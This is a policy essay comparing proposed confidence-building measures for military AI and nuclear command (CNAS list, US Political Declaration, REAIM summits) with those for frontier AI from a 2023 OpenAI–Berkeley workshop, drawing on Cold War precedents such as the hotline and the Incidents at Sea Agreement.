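# Confidence-building measures for military AI and for frontier AI, and whether the two lists can be joined

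## What confidence-building measures are, and the two lists made for AI

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification, an exchange of information or a hotline, that states take to reduce mistrust and the danger of accidental war. The best-known examples date from the Cold War. There are now two separate lists of proposed measures for artificial intelligence (AI). The military list covers AI in weapons, targeting, military decisions and nuclear command. The frontier list covers the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that develop them. A government that wants to talk to a rival about AI will probably encounter both lists and must decide whether they belong in one negotiation. That decision depends first on what confidence-building measures can achieve, and nearly all the evidence on this comes from measures involving warships, army exercises and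 a telegraph line.

### What counts as a confidence-building measure

The United Nations describes confidence-building measures as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries, as Puscas reports in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. A state can take such a measure alone or agree on it with one or many other states.

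*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, defines arms control as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. A treaty that caps the number of submarines is arms control, but a promise to warn nearby ships when submarines are exercising is a confidence-building measure, since it leaves both fleets as large as they were.

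CNAS borrows a scheme of four kinds from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004):

- Information-sharing and communication. The 1963 hotline let the leaders in Washington and Moscow send each other messages directly in a crisis.
- Inspections and observers. In 1986 thirty-five states agreed to let the others inspect their military activities from the air or the ground, with no right of refusal, under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.
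- Rules of the road for military operations. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids American and Soviet ships to simulate attacks on each other.
- Limits on readiness and operations. The same Stockholm Document bars any exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless the state has forecast it two years ahead.

Limits on operations come closest to arms control, though the Stockholm rule restricts what an army does in a given year, not the number of tanks it owns. States have been reluctant to accept such constraints. Puscas finds that they appear less often in multilateral agreements than promises to share information or cooperate, and more often in bilateral and regional agreements.

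Measures described as "voluntary" differ in legal force. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment with no legal force, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement was a signed accord with obligations in it. Even a measure without legal force creates expectations. According to Puscas, states that abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary practices, such as reporting on their nuclear activities, met stern political reactions. A government should consider the political consequences of leaving before it joins.

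### How a measure lowers the risk

Suppose a state assembles forty thousand troops near its border for a drill. The neighbouring state cannot tell the drill from the start of an invasion, and waiting to find out is dangerous, so it mobilises. The first state takes the mobilisation for a threat. Neither wanted a war, but each has misread the other's intentions and now has a reason to move first.

Now suppose the first state had announced the drill six weeks earlier, with its dates, size and purpose, and had invited observers. The neighbour could compare what it was told with what it saw, and stay calm if the two matched. If they did not match, or if troops appeared unannounced, it would have an early warning, so the measure is useful even against a rival that turns out to be hostile. Krepon (1998) points out in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking* that when a state ignores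 agreed guidelines, its neighbours have good reason to raise their alert.

A shared procedure works more simply, since two captains who know the same signals can avoid a collision without judging each other's motives.

In both cases the aim is to prevent a war that nobody chose. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state feels a need to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. AI could create more chances for error. CNAS argues that as military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge what a rival's forces can do, although AI used for intelligence could also make this easier. Intentions also become harder to judge. If an autonomous drone fires on a patrol, the other side must guess whether a leader ordered the attack, a programmer failed to foresee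 the situation, or something broke. States also have little experience to go on. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that until states have seen a new technology in combat they cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and that talking can help them learn faster.

A state planning an attack can also send friendly messages, so a friendly message on its own carries little information. It becomes credible when a hostile state would have to give up something important to send it, or when someone can check it. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (Hughes, 2024) reproduces NATO's 1983 aims for the European talks, one of which was to make it hard for the Eastern bloc to comply with the measures and still mount an effective attack. Krepon gives a smaller example from the Kashmir crisis of spring 1990.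 India's army chief moved troops into Kashmir but kept the tanks behind the Indira Gandhi Canal to show that they would not cross into Pakistan, and both countries let American observers monitor their deployments. The tanks were badly placed there for a surprise offensive, and the observers could check where they were.

By the same logic, declarations of principle about AI are weak by themselves. A state's statements about AI ethics will "ring hollow", in the words of CNAS, if it uses AI for internal repression, and they may discredit the norm as well as the state. Statements about careful testing are more credible when the state also spends heavily on institutions that do the testing. CNAS has no case to test this reasoning on, but it is sound, because heavy spending is harder to fake than a statement.

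### The Cold War precedents

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers concluded that their leaders needed a fast, direct channel, and they signed the hotline memorandum the following June. The hotline was a telegraph circuit with a radio backup. Each government agreed to keep its own end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The Americans wanted to reserve the link for emergencies but saw no need to list every qualifying situation in advance. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, records that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. It was used again in the war of 1973. Nobody can show that a clash would otherwise have followed, but the two sides valued the link enough to modernise it three times.

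At sea, recklessness was as much a problem as lack of communication. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes at an American carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the bomber. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use accepted signals and stop simulating attacks. According to FAS's summary, it also required the two sides to give generally three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, share information on incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

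*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. Relations were improving anyway, so the agreement cannot explain the whole drop. The annual meetings give better evidence, because the steps from complaint to change are visible. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans noticed a pattern of harassment, they raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped" (quoted in Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Soviets also complained about how American aircraft joined up on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

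Winkler also describes the agreement's hardest test, which came in April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around one American ship in the Barents Sea. Officials in Washington considered postponing the May review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that a postponement would let Moscow claim a breach and demand a renegotiation. He also argued that the review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents, but skipped the lavish dinners outside the capital.

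The Helsinki measures of 1975 had a slower start. Thirty-five states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but could choose whether to invite observers. For over a decade states applied the measures in a limited and selective way, according to a history published by the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference. Between 1975 and 1986 they gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. The Stockholm Document doubled the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and required states to invite observers to manoeuvres of 17,000 troops or more. States agreed to it only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy.

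### A mixed record

That order of events may mean that improving relations produce good measures, while the measures themselves achieve little. Desjardins argued that enthusiasts had oversold confidence-building measures. Hughes finds little sign that the European measures convinced either bloc that the other's intentions were benign. Governments bargained competitively over the terms and so left gaps in what they disclosed. They came to measure each other's capability rather than intent. The rules were also too rigid to keep up as technology changed what counted as a nearby threat, which is a concern for anyone drafting rules about AI.

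The sceptics are right about trust, but a measure may not need to build it. Krepon separates conflict avoidance, which prudent enemies will accept because neither wants an unnecessary war, from true confidence-building, which takes far more political courage. After 1990, for example, India and Pakistan kept up the practical steps, such as hotlines between commanders and notice of exercises involving more than ten thousand troops, though unevenly. Pakistan put off the gestures of friendship, which included an exchange of military bands and joint mountaineering expeditions.

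Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the fighting of 2020 in the Himalayas, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. CNAS judges that this restraint probably reduced the number of deaths.

The American experience with China is more discouraging. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, and two of them stopped in front of it to force an emergency halt. Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, argues against copying the 1972 agreement for China. He points out that Washington and Moscow both wanted free use of the oceans, whereas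 Washington and Beijing disagree about whether foreign militaries may operate off China's coast at all. Also, most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

His first point is a limit on every measure in this field. The crews that blocked the *Impeccable* understood the situation and wanted the ship to leave, and better information would not have changed that. The dispute has continued through two decades of talks. AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* reported that at the 2025 round, the Americans complained of unsafe Chinese conduct and the Chinese complained of American reconnaissance.

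The talks have also been easier to interrupt than the Soviet ones. They stopped in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post, and Clark notes in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* that the working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024. The talks have since resumed, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted the latest round in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May. According to the Chinese navy's account, reported in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the two sides agreed that communication helps avoid misperception and miscalculation.

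### What the two AI lists are about

An autonomous system is a machine, armed or not, that operates without further human intervention once activated. One example is a drone that continues its patrol after losing its radio link. Such a drone is dangerous partly because commanders cannot recall it if their leaders agree to a ceasefire.

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders, releases or holds back its own weapons. Machines have been part of it for decades. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A modern replacement might,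 and Horowitz sees two problems with that. There is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. And an officer who had come to trust the software might not question a false alarm as Petrov did.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology or summarise intelligence reports. Private companies build most of these models, so a promise between two defence ministries may not cover their developers, much as a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered China's civilian ships.

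Frontier AI is also hard to define. Horowitz calls it a moving target, since people tend to reserve such labels for whatever computers cannot yet do. An observer can count 25,000 troops, but the meaning of "most capable" changes with every major release. Drafters have faced a milder form of this problem before. Puscas notes that European states had no common vocabulary when they agreed on measures for cyberspace in 2013, so one of the measures was to exchange lists of the terms each country used.

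The main source for the military list is the CNAS paper of January 2021. The main source for the frontier list is the proceedings of a workshop that the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held in 2023.

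## What the military lists ask for

The CNAS paper, by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, contains thirteen measures. It presents them as ideas for research and discussion, with their benefits and drawbacks, and does not advocate any of them. The US government's list, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, followed in 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it mostly concerns how a state manages its own forces, and its final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Governments have addressed those in separate statements, some only a sentence long.

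### The CNAS list

The thirteen measures are:

1. Promote norms for the responsible military use of AI.
2. Hold "Track II" dialogues, in which academics and other experts from outside government meet.
3. Hold direct talks between militaries.
4. Agree on a code of conduct.
5. Publicly stress the importance of test and evaluation, the military process of checking that a system works safely and as intended in its defined use.
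6. Publish details of how that process works.
7. Set international standards for testing military AI.
8. Share civilian research on AI safety.
9. Agree on rules for encounters with autonomous systems, in an "international autonomous incidents agreement".
10. Mark autonomous systems to show how autonomous they are.
11. Declare some geographic areas off-limits to autonomous systems.
12. Keep strict human control over nuclear launch decisions.
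13. Prohibit uncrewed platforms that launch nuclear weapons.

The first four measures would suit any military use of AI. The next seven address weaknesses in the technology, such as its tendency to fail in conditions its designers did not foresee. The last two concern nuclear weapons.

Helping a rival test its AI can strengthen the rival, because a weapon that has fewer accidents is a better weapon. CNAS raises this objection to published test procedures, common standards and shared safety research. It has few objections to public statements about testing beyond the concern that too much caution might discourage experimentation. The incidents agreement could fail if a state gains too much by breaking the rules, as happened with submarine warfare in the First World War.

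### Norms, talks and a code of conduct

The Pentagon had already provided an example of norm-setting in 2020, when it adopted five principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Such a statement may reassure other governments a little, and officials inside the state's own bureaucracy can cite it when they argue for more caution. But, as described earlier, the statement is hollow when the state's conduct contradicts it.

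Track II dialogues commit nobody to anything, which makes them safe but limits what they can achieve. A misleading statement does little harm because everyone knows the speakers do not represent their governments. The benefit may come years later, if some participants take government posts.

Talks between militaries can be more specific. If one side sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, the other can ask how the vessel will behave, and both can speak without having to look strong to the public at home. Such talks are hardest to arrange when mistrust is greatest, as the long gap in the US–China maritime talks suggests.

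CNAS has three worries about a code of conduct. A vague code might use up the momentum for anything more precise. Disagreement over details might lead some states to walk away and start rival codes, as has arguably happened with rules for cyberspace. And a state that held back its programmes because it trusted the code would be exposed if others cheated. CNAS thinks this is a particular concern for democracies because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign.

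The worry about rival codes is still relevant. Military AI now has a US-led declaration, a series of summits led by middle powers and several UN processes. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a 2025 report in which the UN secretary-general noted the view that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmentation.

### Marking systems and closing areas

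CNAS suggests that militaries use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to tell others how autonomous a machine is. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, the other pilot believes the signal because the missiles are visible. Autonomy can't be seen in this way, since the same drone might fly under remote control at one time and on its own software at another. Militaries could also reserve certain types of craft for certain behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

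But a military could mark its drones falsely. A navy that wanted its remotely controlled boats left alone, for example, might mark them as autonomous and quick to return fire. Even an accurate mark could mislead, because "levels of autonomy" are hard to define for a machine with several modes, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own systems. CNAS warns that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be worse than ambiguity. Two or three marks, each with a published meaning, would probably have a better chance of working than a graded scale.

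Keeping autonomous systems out of an area is simpler in principle. CNAS suggests doing this in demilitarised zones, along airliner routes, where territorial claims overlap, and in exclusive economic zones, the belts of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. But states dispute the ownership of the most dangerous areas, and a government may fear that staying out will look like giving up its claim. CNAS expects the measure to work best where the parties already accept that a dispute exists and have procedures for keeping their forces apart.

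That condition rules out some of the places where the measure would be most useful. If the United States promised to keep autonomous vessels out of China's economic zone, for example, it would concede part of the argument over whether foreign militaries may operate there. The measure would also be hard to monitor, because an observer who sees a drone in a closed area cannot tell whether a human is flying it. A rule against all uncrewed craft would therefore be easier to check than one against autonomous craft alone.

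### Human control of nuclear launch

Strict human control over launch decisions would rule out any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons. Without such control, a faulty machine could start a nuclear war that no human had chosen. But CNAS gives a serious argument against requiring it.

Suppose a state fears that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. Its president receives a warning that may be false and has a few minutes to decide. Waiting could lose the state its chance to retaliate, so the president is strongly tempted to launch. If the president knew that retaliation would follow an attack automatically, waiting would be safer. The rival would also have less to gain from striking first, because killing the leadership would no longer prevent a reply. A ban on automatic retaliation would bring back both the pressure to launch on a warning that may be false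 and the rival's added incentive to strike first.

The Soviet Union followed this logic with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it would react to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Local commanders apparently still had a role, so anyone drafting a rule on "human control" would have to decide whether a system like this complied.

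The argument for automatic retaliation depends on a machine that never mistakes something else for an attack, and the false alarm of 1983 is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build one. Horowitz expects states that are confident of surviving a first strike to avoid risky automation, and thinks more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might be more tempted. CNAS considers cheating on this measure fairly harmless, because most states would sign only if the rule already matched their practice. By the same reasoning, signing would change little, and the states most tempted to automate would have the strongest reason to refuse.

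The ban on uncrewed launch platforms would cover submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which are meant to return from a mission, but not missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which travel one way. If the software fails or an intruder takes over the communications link, a crew on board can still physically prevent a launch. General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that the B-21 bomber would have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop" on nuclear missions.

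A small nuclear power might want uncrewed platforms because they could stay in the air or under the sea for months, where an attacker would struggle to destroy them. Horowitz accepts that this could make a crisis more stable, but expects most states to care more about keeping control of their weapons. Russia is the major exception. Its military officials have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and President Vladimir Putin has spoken of an underwater nuclear drone, now called Poseidon. Horowitz describes Poseidon as more a torpedo than a platform. If so, the ban as CNAS worded it would not apply. In 2021, CNAS thought agreement would be easier because no nuclear state had deployed such platforms, as far as it knew, and because states could reverse the ban later.

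### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration resembles the code of conduct that CNAS had in mind. The US State Department unveiled a first version on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, negotiated the wording with other governments, and issued a final text that November. The final version, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, fills two pages. It has no legal force. Under its ten measures, a state should:

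- A: have its military organisations adopt the principles and put them into practice
- B: take steps such as legal reviews to make sure that its military AI complies with international law, and consider how AI could help to protect civilians
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence uses, including weapons
- D: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias
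- E: make sure that the people who develop, deploy and use the systems take appropriate care
- F: develop the systems with methods, data and documents that its own defence personnel can understand and audit
- G: train those who use the systems, or approve their use, to understand their limits and not to trust them too readily
- H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them
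- I: test each system rigorously throughout its life, and check that a system which keeps learning does not lose its safety features
- J: build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves

These measures cover much more than weapons. In a 2023 commentary, Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks, a military lawyer, explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and recruitment software. They also explain that the odd phrase "unintended bias" is used because some bias is intended. For example, an army might want its promotion software to favour people with language skills.

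Endorsing states make six further pledges. They will carry out the ten measures. They will make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. They will support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use, continue discussions among themselves, promote and refine the measures, and engage the rest of the world.

### Whether the Declaration builds confidence

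American officials presented the Declaration as a way to increase transparency and communication and reduce the risk of "inadvertent conflict and escalation", in an official summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). Horowitz counts the Declaration among existing confidence-building measures.

The text gives this description only limited support, because none of the ten measures obliges a state to tell another state anything. An endorsing state could define a patrol drone's purpose, test it, train its operators and fit an off switch, and a neighbour that picked up the drone on radar would learn nothing about it from these steps. Measure F comes closest to requiring disclosure, since it requires methods and data to be "transparent", but Steene and Jenks make clear that it is not meant to open them to anyone outside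 the state's own defence establishment.

Of the six pledges, only the promise to release information would regularly give a rival anything, and each state decides for itself what information is appropriate to release. The continuing discussions are for endorsers, which do not include China or Russia. The pledge to engage other countries could involve a rival, though its stated purpose is to promote the measures.

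However, good management at home does reduce one of the dangers. A drone that its owner has tested and can switch off is less likely to fire on a patrol by mistake, regardless of what a neighbouring state knows about it. The UN's description of confidence-building measures is broad enough to include such steps, and CNAS put the promotion of norms first on its list. The Declaration therefore belongs on the military list, mainly as a standard for each state's own conduct. A government that wants a rival to understand its forces better would have to add measures such as notice of deployments or a channel for questions.

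Meetings of the endorsers might have produced such additions. The first, in March 2024, drew 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Two years later, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's work on helping states build expertise as "previously done" and suggested that another forum take over some of it.

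### What changed between February and November 2023

*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces the twelve points of the declaration's first version. One called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons, but drafters removed that clause before November.

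The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment at a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. Depp (2024), a researcher at CNAS, writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the clause was dropped because many of the governments Washington wanted as endorsers felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would mean accepting them as legitimate. Depp does not say which governments objected.

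The explanation is plausible, but the objection cannot have been absolute. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). More than sixty states, most of them without nuclear weapons, endorsed it.

Other changes received less attention. Under the February text, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles. The November text leaves out "publish", although the pledge to release information partly makes up for this. It also omits a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a call to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI. The off switch, which every system was supposed to have under the February text, became one example of a possible safeguard.

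Depp regards every change except the one to the nuclear clause as an improvement or very minor. The new text is better on training because it adds a warning about trusting a machine's advice too readily. But the loss of the word "publish" and of the discussion of exports matters more if the aim is for rivals to learn about each other. The drafters also moved the promise to keep talking into the six pledges, although Depp reports that they abandoned it.

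### Who has endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's press release of the same name (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States. Akin Gump gives a total of 54 for March 2024, and Horowitz gives 60 in 2026.

China was not on the State Department's list, and Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* calls it "notably absent". Some secondary accounts say that China endorsed the Declaration, probably because they confuse it with the "Call to Action" from the same summit in The Hague. On the day the United States unveiled its Declaration, 57 governments, including China's, agreed to this separate document. It promised a continuing global dialogue and invited states to develop national principles, but it did not commit China to the American measures.

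### Lists and statements on nuclear command

SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) points out that governments have no agreed framework that deals only with AI and nuclear weapons, though outside experts have proposed some. In 2023, Wehsener and colleagues drew up a list devoted to nuclear command for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) combines principles for nuclear command with voluntary national measures, international collaboration, a high-level political declaration and a prohibition on "offensive AI capacities". A state could adopt the national measures by itself, but the prohibition would count as arms control.

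Nuclear powers have so far preferred short statements. China did not sign the Seoul document of September 2024, which includes a clause on nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

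The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the Seoul clause. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not what software may do beforehand, when it detects an apparent attack or advises the person deciding. The 1983 false alarm arose at that earlier stage, although a human had the final say. The three-power commitment of 2022 is stronger here because it also covers actions that inform the decision.

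Larger forums have made less progress. In 2025 the UN secretary-general urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans would make any decision to use them. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons the same year, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Britain, France and China had already endorsed human control in some form, so they are unlikely to have been objecting to the basic idea.

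A commitment on human control seems easiest to reach among the nuclear powers themselves, because states without nuclear weapons resisted the clause in the Declaration and the nuclear powers resisted this text from the whole Assembly. Depp recommends seeking it at the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council, but expects Russia to resist. India, Pakistan and Israel would need a separate approach.

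### The 2026 summit and the Shenzhen talks

The Hague and Seoul summits belong to a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Eighty-five states attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 signed its "Pathways to Action" at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States or China. Both had endorsed the 2023 document, and the United States had also endorsed the one from 2024.

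The document contains twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. An expert commission created by the first summit had recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but RSIS notes that the summit adopted neither. The lack of a dialogue mechanism is a serious gap for confidence-building, because the Incidents at Sea Agreement owed much to its annual reviews.

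Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) also describes a shift in American policy, from multilateral leadership under President Joe Biden to a more isolationist approach under President Donald Trump. UN votes reflect this shift. Bruun and colleagues record that the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed its successor in December 2025. It also voted against a resolution on military AI that passed by 167 votes to 5.

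China's refusal in A Coruña is harder to interpret, because China says it supports human control. A Chinese position reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* calls for weapon systems to "always remain under human control" and for the UN to play its due role. Horowitz and Kahn advise the middle powers to carry on regardless of how far the United States and China take part. That could spread good practice among the states that attend, but it would do little to stop Washington and Beijing from misreading each other.

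The two governments have continued to discuss the subject, and Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. Neither government put that agreement into a written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

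If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, because it covers every military decision made with AI and not only nuclear use. But "involved" is a weak word, since it would describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute. And without an agreed text, neither side could show that the other had broken its promise. A negotiator could reasonably take the Shenzhen talks as a sign that both leaders might accept a broader commitment, but would do better to start drafting from the 2024 statement, because it exists in writing.

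## What the frontier lists ask for

Governments negotiated the Political Declaration and the summit documents, but the main frontier list came from a workshop that OpenAI helped to organise. In 2023 its Geopolitics Team and a security research lab at Berkeley invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to design measures for "foundation models", the wider class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results that August in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*.

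### How the workshop made its list

The 23 named authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models on its website. Some participants knew the military side well, including Depp of CNAS and Wehsener, whose list for nuclear command is described above. None of the named authors gives a Chinese or Russian affiliation, though some participants chose to remain anonymous. This weakens a list meant to reassure rivals, because nobody from a rival country is on record as finding the measures reassuring.

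Participants heard presentations and worked in small groups on possible measures. Shoker and colleagues sort them into four categories adapted from the UN's disarmament office. They do not rank the measures, and they warn that some are less feasible than others.

The workshop concentrated on three harms: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperceptions that AI makes worse. A government might not know whether content is genuine. In March 2022, for example, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A government also might not know whether a person or a machine made a decision. The proceedings illustrate this with a case from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had at first identified the plane as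 military. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian but didn't say so because he trusted Aegis more. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that they drew such examples from related technologies because the risks from foundation models were still new or unconfirmed.

The participants settled on seven measures:

1. Crisis hotlines between rival states.
2. Incident sharing, in which developers or governments report failures and misuse of models.
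3. System cards and similar documents, in which a developer publishes a model's intended uses, limits and test results.
4. Content provenance and watermarks, which help people to tell where a text, image or recording came from.
5. Collaborative red-teaming, in which several parties try to make a model fail or reveal dangerous abilities, so that its developer can deal with them.
6. Table-top exercises.
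7. Sharing of datasets and evaluations, including collections of requests that a model ought to refuse.

### Table-top exercises and provenance

In a table-top exercise, participants rehearse a crisis by talking instead of moving forces. The organisers write a scenario, assign roles and release the story in stages. At each stage the participants explain what they would do, whom they would call and what they would need to know first. Afterwards they review their decisions together.

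Suppose Chinese and American experts play out a crisis over a video in which an American admiral appears to order a blockade. The American team decides to say nothing until its intelligence agencies have examined the video, which will take six hours. The Chinese team assumes an innocent government would deny the order within an hour, so it takes the silence as confirmation. Neither team would have found this mismatch by reading the other's published policies. In a real crisis it might have led to a mobilisation, but in the exercise the teams discuss issuing a quick provisional denial.

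Shoker and colleagues expect such exercises to teach states about each other's emergency procedures and reveal dangers nobody had considered. Exercises can also train officials who have little experience of the technology. Nobody has to disclose how a real model works, because the organisers can write whatever abilities they like into the scenario.

The main difficulty is getting rivals to attend. The proceedings acknowledge that even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low. They suggest adding foundation models to Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022, but China and Russia are unlikely to send teams. The UN's disarmament research institute, which the proceedings also suggest, would be a better host, and a Track II meeting would also be a better setting. Even there, participants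 might describe the procedures they want rivals to think they follow, and an honest account of how slowly a government reacts could help an attacker. Exercises are therefore better for exposing misunderstandings than for measuring a rival's readiness.

Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how people have changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has developed a standard that lets a file carry a cryptographically protected statement of its origin, such as the AI model that produced it, and of later edits. Watermarking is a weaker method, in which software hides a pattern in a model's output for a detector to find. Someone can often remove the pattern by paraphrasing the text or compressing the image, or can add it to a genuine photograph to make it look fake.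 Not every developer will use these tools, and states that benefit from ambiguity may avoid them, but Shoker and colleagues point out that a state can commit on its own to using them in its diplomacy. That is probably their best use, because although a missing mark doesn't show whether a hostile video is real, a signature lets a rival check that a message really came from the foreign ministry.

The workshop deliberately left out cyber risks. According to a footnote, the subject deserves its own forum, given existing legal work on cyber operations, NATO's statements on what counts as cyber war, and UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. The omission is a little awkward because the participants borrowed several ideas from cybersecurity, including the Locked Shields exercise and emergency teams that respond to computer breaches.

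### What is new about these measures

During the Cold War, the governments that agreed to confidence-building measures also controlled the ships and troops those measures covered. With foundation models, companies hold much of the information a rival would want. They can carry out several of the measures without waiting for their governments, though a crisis hotline still needs a government at each end. Even if their foreign ministries were not speaking, an American and a Chinese developer could compare lists of requests their models should refuse, although American export rules restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information.

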